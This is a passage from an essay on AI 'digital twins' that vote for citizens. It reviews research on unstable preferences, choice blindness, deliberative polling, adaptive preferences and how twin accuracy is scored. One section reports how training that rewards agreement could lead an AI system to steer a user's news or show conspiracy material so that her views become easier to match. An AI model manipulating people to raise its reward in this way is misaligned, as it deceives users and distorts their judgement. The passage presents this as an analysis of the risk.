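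Each method of asking can give quite consistent results, so this differs from answering at random. Dina may think mainly about families who need homes when she has to choose between the flats and the car park, but mainly about money when she has to say how much extra tax she would pay for the flats. Twins trained on the two kinds of question could then vote differently, and it isn't obvious that either would be wrong about her.

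### Defending someone else's answers

Experiments on *choice blindness* test whether people notice when someone swaps their answer for a different one. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, describe one from the 2010 Swedish general election, in which a left-wing and a right-wing coalition were close in the polls. They recruited people in Malmö and Lund who still intended to vote. Each participant marked their voting intention on a scale between the two coalitions, then rated twelve statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased".

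While 113 of the participants filled in the form, the experimenter secretly completed a second one that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the original answers by sleight of hand. On average this changed 6.8 answers per person. Participants had to explain about four of the altered answers, and they corrected only 22% of these. Those who made corrections thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected a trick. The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the side they had not intended to vote for.

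People whose answers had been secretly altered moved their voting intentions towards the false total by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale. A control group of 47 people with unaltered answers moved by less than 2. According to Hall and colleagues, 48% of the people they deceived were willing to consider switching coalition, while polls put the share of such voters at 10% at most. But the 48% includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Little more than a third switched camps, became undecided or stopped being undecided. Hall and colleagues also measured the change minutes after the trick, so it may not have lasted until election day.

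*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) later tested how long such changes last. In Sweden, 140 people rated policies on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers across the midpoint of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. A week later, 41% of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side from the person's original view, compared with 12% of unaltered answers. In a repeat with 232 people, the figures were 47% and 17%. The shift was larger among people who had to give reasons for the false answer than among those who only read it out.

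These comparisons exaggerate the lasting effect, because people were more likely to accept a false answer if they had been less confident of the original, and those less confident answers might have drifted more anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the answers to alter were chosen at random. On that basis, the trick moved attitudes by about 5 points out of 100 after a week in the first experiment and by about 7 in the second. The effect is real but modest, and Strandberg and colleagues stress that people's views were generally stable without interference.

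Argentine voters were harder to move. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) adapted the Swedish method before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. In a face-to-face version, the 56 participants noticed 40% of the alterations, and nobody who had named a candidate switched. In an online version, the 3,106 people who completed it missed 55% of the alterations. The researchers then told them that, according to a complex algorithm, their opinions were closer to those of the candidate they did not support. Only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

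Even when they missed an alteration, the Argentines were less confident in the false answer than in their real ones. Some who refused to switch had strong feelings against the other party, and others thought the questions left out what mattered to them. In the Swedish election study, about half of those who resisted the false total cited their ideology or how they had voted before. So people seem more firmly attached to a party than to a particular policy position, at least in a polarised election. Even party loyalty can loosen, though. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

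This is a difficulty for augmented democracy, which is meant to free citizens from parties' bundles of policies by having a twin vote on one policy at a time. The twin would be relying on the less stable part of people's political opinions.

### What averaging can recover

Researchers who think attitudes are stable blame much of this instability on the survey questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions, rather than vague views among voters, explained the instability Converse had found. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad issue, and found that the averages were far more stable than the answers to single questions.

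The arithmetic is simple if the errors in different answers are independent. Suppose nobody's attitude changes between two interviews, but answers to any one question are so noisy that their correlation between the interviews is only 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If r is this correlation and an analyst averages k equally good questions, the averages have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

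With ten questions, this is 4/4.6, or about 0.87. People who look fickle on each question can therefore have quite stable views on the issue as a whole.

This is a good reply to Converse and also fits Zaller's account. If Dina answered questions about the flats on many different days, the share of yeses would approach two-thirds, and her twin would learn that she leans in favour. The reply also supports using models to estimate what a population thinks about broad issues.

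Averaging helps a voting twin less. Dina's average over ten questions about housing shows her general view of building homes, but the twin has to vote on one car park. She may want more homes and still think this is the wrong place for them. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the questions share. If every question concerns money, the average will contain the bias that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in prices. And if Dina changed her mind in March, averaging her answers over the past year gives her old view more weight than her new one.

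### The same patients, on different days

Moral choices might be steadier, since people often care more about them than about tax rules. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Moral Change or Noise* by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, dependent children, past crimes and the years of life they would gain. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

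Participants gave their less frequent answer about 6% of the time on the steadiest of the six pairs and about 20% of the time on the least steady. Someone who gives her less frequent answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Answers were steadiest when nearly every consideration favoured one patient, and less steady when the considerations were more evenly divided.

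Keswani and colleagues also fitted a choice model to each person's answers in each session. The models for two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests that some people's priorities were really changing. If the instability were pure noise, the time between sessions should make no difference, just as it made none for Converse's question about power and housing.

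The researchers then trained models to predict each participant's other choices. They compared people whose answers and fitted models were both steadier than average with people for whom both were less steady. Models that learned from one person's data had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. The gap was only 5 points for a language model that learned from everyone's answers, but that model made more errors for every group. Among the unsteady participants, errors also tended to increase with time after training. This gives some support to Hidalgo's suggestion that preferences should have an expiry date, but it also limits how accurate any twin can be.

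An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), had fewer participants but more sessions. It analysed responses from 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger experiment, people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs, and 1% of the time or less on three easy ones. They took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause.

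Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger experiment, models of the same person from different days made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models that learn from only 60 answers will disagree somewhat even if the person is consistent. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, and models of the same simulated person agreed about 89% of the time. Inconsistency in real people's answers therefore accounted for perhaps nine percentage points of the disagreement.

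Models of different people agreed about 73% of the time, so a person's choices on another day seem to be only slightly better evidence of her judgement than a stranger's choices. The difference is probably larger than this comparison suggests, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions but fitted each same-person model to only one session, which leaves more room for error.

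Both studies used laypeople with nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might answer more consistently. In both studies, answers were unstable mainly in close cases, which are also the most informative about how a person weighs one feature against another. Almost anyone would give a kidney to a patient with the stronger claim on every count, so that choice provides little evidence of how much a person cares about waiting time.

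People can give different answers to a close question on different days without being confused or having a change of heart. Dina may say yes one day and no the next because she thinks the arguments for and against the flats are about equally good. In that case she loses little whichever way the twin votes. But the decision matters to the people it affects, as Boerstler and colleagues point out about kidney allocation. A family waiting for a flat has a reason to object if the decision depends on Dina's mood on 31 March.

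Keswani and colleagues found that people with steadier answers relied increasingly on a single feature as the sessions went on. A model should follow their earlier choices if they had grown tired and taken a shortcut, but their later ones if practice had taught them what they cared about most. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers call for data on people's reasons, such as the interviews that the next section describes.

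To combine a person's old and new answers, a designer has to assume something about why they differ. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if the person is learning, but weighting all answers equally is better if the differences are noise.

### The view before deliberation and the view after it

People can also change their minds for good reasons, and a *deliberative poll* gives them the chance to. The organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

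In September 2019 James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together near Dallas for America in One Room, an event held over a long weekend. One proposal would have forced undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before they could apply to live and work in the United States. Support for it among the Republican participants fell from 79% before the weekend to 40% afterwards. A control group, who answered the same questions but did not attend, changed their views much less.

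It is unclear whether a twin voting on behalf of one of these Republicans should have predicted her view before the weekend or her view after it. The earlier view was the one she actually held, and an ordinary referendum would have counted it. She could also check whether the twin had represented it correctly. But advocates of twins say that people lack the time to study each question. If a twin reproduces the opinion she holds for lack of time, she avoids a trip to the polling station, but her vote is still poorly informed.

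A particular person's later view is very hard to predict. Support fell from 79% to 40%, so at most about 51% of the original supporters (40 in every 79) can have kept their view. A model given only these totals could predict each supporter's later view little better than a coin toss. Better data on individuals might help, but nobody can check a prediction about someone who never attends such a weekend.

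It is also unclear which deliberation the model should simulate. Different briefing papers, experts or fellow participants might have led the same person to a different view. If the city's planners wrote the briefing on the flats, the twin's prediction of what Dina would think after reflection may depend heavily on what they chose to include.

In Dina's case, there is a strong case for following the later view if she really did study the plans in March, because the thinking was her own. If she didn't, voting against the flats because she would have changed her mind overrides the only view she has. A twin could instead show her the arguments that changed the minds of people who started out with similar views. She might ignore them, but if they persuaded her, the new view would at least be hers.

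### Preferences that the system changes

So far, the twin has only observed Dina, but a system that sends her summaries, asks her questions and reports its votes may also affect what she thinks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why a system's designers may unintentionally reward such influence.

Suppose a company trains Dina's twin to match her opinion at the end of each month, and the twin also chooses which news about the flats she sees. If the twin doesn't influence her, she favours the flats on 60% of days, so it can match her at most 60% of the time, by voting yes. If a month of traffic stories would make her say no on 95% of days, the twin can match her 95% of the time by sending her those stories and voting no. Training that rewards agreement would favour doing this, even if nobody wanted Dina to oppose the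 flats.

Scoring the system continuously doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects at first, and the system loses 100 points. The material then makes him a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each further item. By the third item it is 100 points ahead, so any system that plans at least that far ahead has an incentive to convert him. A shorter planning horizon removes some incentives of this kind but creates others. For example, clickbait raises the score immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead takes account of the trust that clickbait destroys.

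Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count when a person's preferences change:

| Whose judgement counts | The problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to turn her into someone who is easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| The person at the start | Her first view becomes fixed, even if she later has good reason to change it |
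| The person as she would have developed without the system | The system cannot help her to think better than she would have alone, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on altering how her views develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with no regard for later effects | Quick influence, such as clickbait, still pays |
| One version of her that the designer treats as correct | The designer has to choose the version |
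| Every version of her, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction is often the only option left |

Carroll and colleagues use small, artificial examples and don't measure how often real systems influence people in these ways. They also point out that the same numbers can describe welcome influence. If Bob's story were about a good teacher and a reluctant pupil, most people would want the lesson to continue. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so someone has to judge which influences are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

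The choice-blindness experiments suggest that a twin could influence its owner by accident. Suppose it wrongly predicts that Dina opposes the flats, votes no, and tells her it did so because she cares about traffic. Hidalgo's design relies on users to correct such mistakes, but many of the Swedish participants failed to correct false answers, and some later adopted the views they had defended. Dina might do the same, and her new opinion would then confirm the prediction. People may be more sceptical of a machine's guess than of what they take to be their own handwriting, and the Argentine voters were mostly unmoved by an algorithm's supposed assessment of them. Still, a designer shouldn't treat an uncorrected vote as strong evidence that the twin was right.

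Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can make this comparison for Dina, who either received the summaries or didn't. A city could estimate the influence on a group by withholding the summaries from randomly chosen residents. If 60% of the residents without summaries still supported the flats at the end of March, but only 45% of those with them did, the summaries would have lowered support by about 15 points. This wouldn't show whether the summaries had swayed Dina, or whether they had misled people or simply informed them.

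## Values that a list of preferences leaves out

The second half of the third premise in the case for delegation is that the stable preference a model finds is also what the person values. Suppose Dina has held the same view of the flats for years, and her digital twin has a complete and accurate list of how she ranks every pair of policies. She might still wish she ranked some of them differently, and the list wouldn't include her reasons for any of the rankings.

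### Wanting to want something else

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. One hates his addiction, wants to stop, and wants to act on that desire rather than on his desire for the drug. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. A record of what the two men take would be the same for both.

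If Ana strongly wants to keep her parking space but thinks the wish is selfish and would like to be rid of it, a twin that follows her strongest desire votes against the bus lane, whereas one that follows her second-order desire, to be rid of that wish, votes for it.

A defender of preferences can reply that the list leaves nothing out in this case. On this view, a preference is a person's ranking of the options, all things considered, so the unwilling addict prefers to stop but fails to act on that preference. His second-order desire is then just good evidence of what he prefers.

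But second-order desires aren't always good evidence. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that they are only more desires, and it is unclear why a wish about a wish should have more authority than the wish itself. A gay man raised in a strict church may wish that he didn't want men, and later come to see that wish, rather than his desire for men, as foreign to him. Watson thought we should look instead at what the person judges to be worth wanting. Besides recording Ana's unease about her parking space, her twin would need to record whether she thinks the unease is justified or is merely embarrassed in front of her neighbours.

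### Preferences fitted to poor options

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to ask why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what people can get. Philosophers call such wants *adaptive preferences*. A planner who goes by the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping grapes from him.

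Amartya Sen discussed a survey taken in 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal. Nearly half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, but only about 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because people who have long been deprived learn to expect and complain of little. Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. The men there earned more, and only they could move up to better jobs. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. A model trained on what she said and did would probably have predicted that she had no interest in an equal-pay law, and the prediction might have been right.

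In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish preferences that change through learning or reasoning from those that change by adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment. An adapted preference is no better informed than the one it replaced, so a designer can't assume that a person's latest view is her best. Giving more facts to someone whose preferences have adapted in this way may not change her view.

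Giving adapted preferences less weight as a remedy would require someone to decide which preferences are adapted, and Uma Narayan argued in 2002 that outsiders often get this wrong. She discussed women in a Muslim community in Old Delhi who wore the veil, disliking some things about it and valuing others. She saw them as bargaining under constraint, much as people do everywhere, rather than as dupes. In a voting system, the remedy would also fall mainly on the poor, since they have had the most to adapt to, and so it would mainly be poor people whose twins overruled them.

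Adapting preferences to circumstances can also be sensible. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has no reason to want her old preferences back. Elster separated cases partly by whether a person reshaped her wants deliberately or they changed without her noticing. He also thought it revealing if a preference would reverse as soon as the options changed. The fox would presumably find the grapes sweet if he could reach them, but someone who had tasted them and disliked them would not.

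A twin can't run that test on Jayamma's past record, which contains only the options she had. It could present her with a new option, such as another kiln that pays women the same as men, and invite her opinion without overruling her. Nussbaum proposed that governments guarantee everyone certain basic opportunities and let people decide whether to use them, which would limit what a majority may vote for without changing Jayamma's own vote.

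### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff once asked students on an environmental ethics course about a plan by Walt Disney Enterprises to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a near-wilderness valley in Sequoia National Park. *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (Sagoff, 2007) describes a 35-million-dollar resort designed for 14,000 visitors a day. Only about six students had visited the valley or thought they would while it remained undeveloped. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (Keat, 1994) reports that many of the students were enthusiastic about visiting the resort, but almost all of them thought the government should not allow it.

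This is harder to explain than Omar's support for a levy on his own online orders. Omar might back the levy because he would gain from having shops nearby, but hardly any of the students expected to use the valley. Sagoff argues that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to achieve what they think is right for the community. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, he describes the same split in himself. He speeds but wants the police to enforce the speed limit. He loves his car and hates the bus, but votes for candidates who promise to tax petrol to pay for public transport.

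A twin trained on the students' holiday spending would have voted for the resort. An economist could try to fix this by asking the students how much they would pay to keep the valley wild and adding their answers to the calculation. But when researchers ask such questions, many people refuse to name a sum, or name an infinite one. Sagoff thinks they are right to refuse. A student who says the resort would be wrong is making a claim she can give reasons for, and the amount she would pay has no more bearing on whether it is true than jurors' preferences have on whether a defendant is guilty.

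Keat agrees with much of this but thinks Sagoff misidentifies the conflict. Many Americans believe that a good society gives everybody plenty of chances to enjoy what they can buy. If Sagoff had asked the students to think about other people who would love to ski there, they would have had to weigh two public values, and a vote for the resort would have been no more selfish than a vote to protect the valley.

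If Keat is right, discarding a citizen's purchases and keeping her votes and political statements is a good start but still leaves much unknown about her values. The students' answers show that they put the valley above their own holidays, but much less about how they would weigh it against the holidays of 14,000 other people a day, which is closer to what a planning vote decides.

### What a person would want if she knew more

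Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what they would want under better conditions. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

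It matters that the fully informed self is wanting things for the actual self, because someone who knew everything would not want to look at a map, but would want his lost and ignorant self to look at one.

A theory of this kind appeals to the designer of a twin. It deals well with Ana's false belief about ambulances, because someone can tell her the truth and see what she does. It also handles Lonnie's case, because he can drink some water and notice that he feels better.

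Nobody can tell Ana everything relevant to a housing policy, so the designer has to predict how she would react to information she will never have. Nobody can check this prediction, as with a deliberative poll she never attends. If she objects to the vote, the designer can always reply that she isn't well enough informed. The designer is then relying on a theory about Ana instead of observing her. The theory also has to specify how she learns the facts because, as David Velleman pointed out in 1988, the same facts can move a person differently depending on how someone presents them.

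Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. They suggest that a system could combine a model of how people reason under limited time and attention with a formal account of good reasoning about values, to infer what someone would want if she thought harder. Much of the decision would then depend on the formal account. According to Resources' *Environmental Economics*, Sagoff similarly accuses environmental economists of substituting hypothetical choices for actual ones and indulging in paternalism.

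A cautiously designed twin could avoid this by correcting one false belief at a time and asking Ana whether each correction changes her mind, but that would be much less than Brandt or Railton proposed.

### When neither option is better

A complete list of preferences ranks one option in every pair above the other or counts the two as equal. Ruth Chang is the best-known defender of the view that some pairs fit neither description. For example, Ana might think carefully about whether her city should pay for a library or a clinic and conclude that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good either.

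1. She judges that the library is not better than the clinic, nor the clinic better than the library.
2. The city offers to open the library one extra evening a month. She judges this improved library slightly better than the original.
3. She still doesn't judge the improved library better than the clinic.
4. If the library and the clinic had been exactly equal, any improvement to the library would have made it better than the clinic.
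5. So the library and the clinic were not equal.

Many philosophers call such options incomparable. Chang calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Either way, an ordinary choice model can't represent Ana's judgements, because it gives each option a single number. If neither the library nor the clinic has the higher number, both must have the same one, say 5. The improved library then gets slightly more, say 5.1, which puts it above the clinic. In the log-odds model from Ana's bus lane example, a gap of 0.1 gives a 52.5% probability that she would choose the improved library. A twin that votes for the more likely answer would therefore vote for it, even though Ana hasn't judged it better than the clinic.

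This causes trouble when many twins do it, even though Ana can hardly complain that hers picked the worse option. If 10,000 residents find the choice as hard as Ana does and vote more or less at random, about 5,000 will vote each way. If they all use twins built on the same language model, and the model puts each resident's chance of choosing the library at 52.5%, every twin votes for the likelier option and the library gets all 10,000 votes.

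Critics of the argument say that Ana may not know which option is better, or that "better" is too vague to settle the case. If she doesn't know, a probability is a reasonable summary of the evidence, and more thought might give her an answer. These explanations are hard to tell apart by introspection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental work that they take to show that some people's preferences are incomplete. Their own example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

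They recommend models that can leave such pairs unranked. One way is to score each option separately on each value. Say the library scores 6 for learning and 2 for health, and the clinic 2 and 6. Let r be the number of points of health that one point of learning is worth to Ana, so that

library = 6r + 2

clinic = 2r + 6

If Ana will say only that r is between 0.5 and 2, the clinic wins by 7 to 5 when r is 0.5, and the library wins by 14 to 10 when r is 2. Raising the library's learning score to 6.2 improves the library at every r but doesn't settle the choice, because the clinic still wins by 7 to 5.1 when r is 0.5. Raising the score to 11 would make the library win throughout the range. A twin built this way could vote when one option wins across the whole range and leave the other decisions to Ana.

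A ballot paper would also force Ana to choose. But Chang has argued that people can sometimes settle a hard choice by committing to one side, which gives them a reason they didn't have before. Ana may therefore be making up her mind as she marks the paper, rather than reporting a preference she already had.

### How people chose between kidney patients

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same type of kidney decision as in the repeated surveys. Participants imagined advising a hospital committee on its rules. They said which facts about patients should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices. The researchers tailored one pair to each person and took the other two from an earlier study in which people had often changed their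 answers.

Many participants began by setting aside some of the features. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter and chose the patient who would gain five more years of life. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. When the decision was still hard, some went by a single important feature, while others gave each patient points. One gave three points to one patient and two to the other, then checked that the features she cared about most favored the patient with more points.

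A linear choice model, like the one for Ana's bus lane, misses much of this. One participant thought it mattered whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two. If a linear model gives each dependent a weight of 0.6, a patient's score rises by 0.6 for the first dependent and by another 0.6 for the second. For this participant, the second increase should be zero. No single weight is right for both increases, and more data would only estimate a compromise weight more precisely. A linear model also fails when one feature changes the importance of another. For example, two participants thought that dependents mattered only if the dependents, or the patient, were young.

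Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with weights. For the participants just described, a richer model might ignore small differences, record only whether someone has dependents, compare the most important remaining feature, and add up points only if that doesn't settle the choice. The model would need a different set of rules for each person. Neural networks could learn such patterns without anyone listing the rules, but neither the designer nor the citizen could easily check whether the model weighs things as the citizen does.

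Some of what participants said in the interviews would not appear in any set of weights or rules. Those who agreed that waiting time mattered gave different reasons. Some thought it showed how urgently a patient needed a kidney, some thought it showed how long she had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it was fair to take people in order. They could all make the same choices today, but if a new treatment made dialysis painless, those who cared about suffering would have less reason to count waiting time, while those who cared about taking people in order would have as much reason as before.

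Four of the 20 people interviewed changed a view they had expressed earlier in the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Two others revised their opinion of dependents when asked for their reasons. These four were partly forming their views during the interview, so a twin built from the first ten minutes would have differed from one built at the end.

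The study is small, and it may overstate how complicated most decisions are because two of its three comparisons were chosen for their difficulty. Most participants said that weighing features came closest to what they did, although they couldn't give exact weights. They decided quickly when every important feature favoured the same patient, and a linear model would be adequate in those cases. The researchers didn't test whether richer models predict better. People can also misdescribe their own reasoning, as when the Swedish voters defended answers they had never given.

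### Whether preferences are the right target

*AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, which researchers in the field commonly treat as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, though they offer their paper as a critical review and research agenda rather than a decisive proof. In their view, "preference" is a thin concept because a preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. People construct their preferences from richer concepts such as honesty, health or beauty. They evaluate the options under several of these, trade off the results where they can, and then decide.

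A system that learns only people's final rankings has little basis for predicting their views on new options. Suppose Ana ranks the bus lane above the parking because of her neighbours who cannot drive, and the city now proposes to replace the bus with subsidised taxis. The system can predict almost nothing about her view of the taxis from that ranking. If it also knew her reason, it could predict that she would judge the taxis by whether those neighbours could use them.

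Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning preferences is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade price against quality. They propose that an assistant that acts across a person's whole life should instead follow standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a twin, these might include asking the person when she has no settled view, and not steering her towards views that are easier to serve.

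The best argument for relying on preferences is that it lets people judge what is good for them. The economist John Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. Someone has to apply each of the corrections discussed above, for example by deciding that Jayamma's contentment is sour grapes or choosing which facts Ana would have to learn. A government or company that does this needs an official theory of the good, and it will use that theory to correct the votes of citizens who reject it. A system that accepts preferences as they are can serve both a skier and a conservationist without deciding which of them is right. It can also include much of what the critics care about, since Ana's ranking, all things considered, already reflects her duties and her views as a citizen.

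Even Harsanyi corrected people's preferences, however, setting aside those that rest on factual errors or careless reasoning and excluding malicious ones such as sadism and envy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't want an official theory either, so they appeal to agreement. But people who disagree about the bus lane will probably also disagree about how a good voting assistant should behave, and they may have to settle that by a vote, which counts preferences again.

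The two positions are closer than they look if the person corrects the twin herself. A twin could store Ana's reasons alongside her rankings, use them to infer her view of the taxis, and show her the reason it used. She could then delete or amend that reason, so the judgement would remain hers. This takes more of her time than letting the twin vote without consulting her. It also does not help the twin vote on the library and the clinic. Ana has not yet made a judgement about them, so respecting her judgement means leaving the ballot blank until she does.

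## Predicting a particular person's answers

The fourth premise in the case for delegation is that a model can predict how a particular citizen would answer a question she has not yet answered. Researchers can test this directly by building a digital twin of a person, asking both the same questions, and comparing the answers.

The simplest way to score twins is by the share of their answers that match their owners', but this can be misleading. Suppose 800 of a town's 1,000 residents support a proposal. A program that guesses "agree" for everyone is right 80% of the time, though it uses no information about any resident and misrepresents every opponent. A twin has to beat this guess before its accuracy is evidence that it represents its owner. Twins that beat it may still represent opponents badly. If they are right about 95% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents, their overall accuracy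 is (760 + 80)/1,000 = 84%, but 120 of the 200 opponents have a twin that votes for the proposal.

### Building and scoring a twin

Most twins consist of an ordinary language model and a prompt. The prompt contains information about one person and an instruction to answer a new question as that person would. The model stays the same, so it can be used for everyone's twin. The information may be a few demographic facts, such as age, education and party, or it may include hundreds of survey answers or an interview transcript. Some designs also search the person's past answers for those closest to the new question. A more expensive method is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights using examples of people's answers.

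Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about topics ranging from their life story to their views on current issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games. The researchers withheld each answer from the twin that had to predict it and removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

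The first version of the study reported that the interview-based twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is a ratio. If a person repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68% of her answers, the twin scores 68/80 = 85%. Twins based on demographics alone scored about 70% on the same scale.

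It is reasonable to allow for people's inconsistency, but dividing by the rate at which they match their own answers raises every score, including that of a blind guess. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer language model, and now report the raw figures. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Guessing the sample's most common answer to every question matched 59.3% of answers, or 75% on the ratio scale. The demographic twins matched 60.4% (76% on the ratio scale) and the interview twins 69.4% (87%). The interviews clearly helped, but guessing the most common answer achieves most of that 87% without any information about the person.

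A ratio of 100% wouldn't mean a perfect twin either. If someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, her answers on two occasions agree only 68% of the time. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 80% of the time.

### Separating the person from the average

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) proposes a stricter test that starts by splitting each answer into parts. Suppose residents rate their support for a night bus from 0 to 100. The average answer, or *item mean*, is 60, and Ana answers 85, so her deviation from the item mean is +25. A month later the average is the same but she answers 75, a deviation of +15. If her deviation would average +20 over many repetitions, then 20 points are stable and the rest of each deviation is noise. Some of the stable part may have nothing to do with buses. If Ana rates everything 4 points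 higher than other people do, the other 16 points are specific to this question, and a twin voting on night buses most needs to predict those 16.

Ahn and colleagues score a twin by subtracting the average answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's prediction. They then square the correlation between the two sets of deviations, which gives the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions explain. Predicting the average answer for everyone earns no credit, because it predicts no deviations.

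They applied this score to predictions from four existing datasets. One, from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), covers 19 new studies of people who had already answered over 500 questions. Another, Twin-2K-500, contains those earlier answers. The table also shows ordinary accuracy, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

| Data and language model | Accuracy of the twins | Accuracy of the item mean | Variance in deviations explained |
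|---|---|---|---|
| 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In all four datasets, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the twins. The comparison somewhat favors the average, which was calculated from other participants' answers to the same question. The twins weren't given those answers, and a city would have them only if it had already run a poll. Still, the result shows that an accuracy of 75 need not reflect any knowledge of the individual. It also explains why two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about twins of the same people. Olivier Toubia and colleagues, who built Twin-2K-500, reported that the twins were 88% as accurate as the participants' own repeated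 answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that calculation, they got 89% for the twins and 93% for the average answer.

The predictions contain some personal information, but only a small amount. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the twins in the 19 studies to other participants 10,000 times, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04% every time. Explaining 5.3% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. If answers and predictions both followed bell curves around the average, a twin with that correlation would place the person it models on the correct side of the average about 57% of the time. The 10.8% in the election survey would raise that to about 61%.

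Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. On these questions, 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable. The rest was noise, which no model could predict, so 61.2% is the limit for any predictor. The twins' 5.3% is about 9% of that limit, so most of the variance they missed was stable rather than noise.

Most of the stable variance, 54.8 of the 61.2 points, was specific to particular questions. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Ana's answer last month to a question about the night bus would therefore reveal far more about her view today than her answers to hundreds of other questions. But a delegate has to vote on new bills that Ana has never been asked about.

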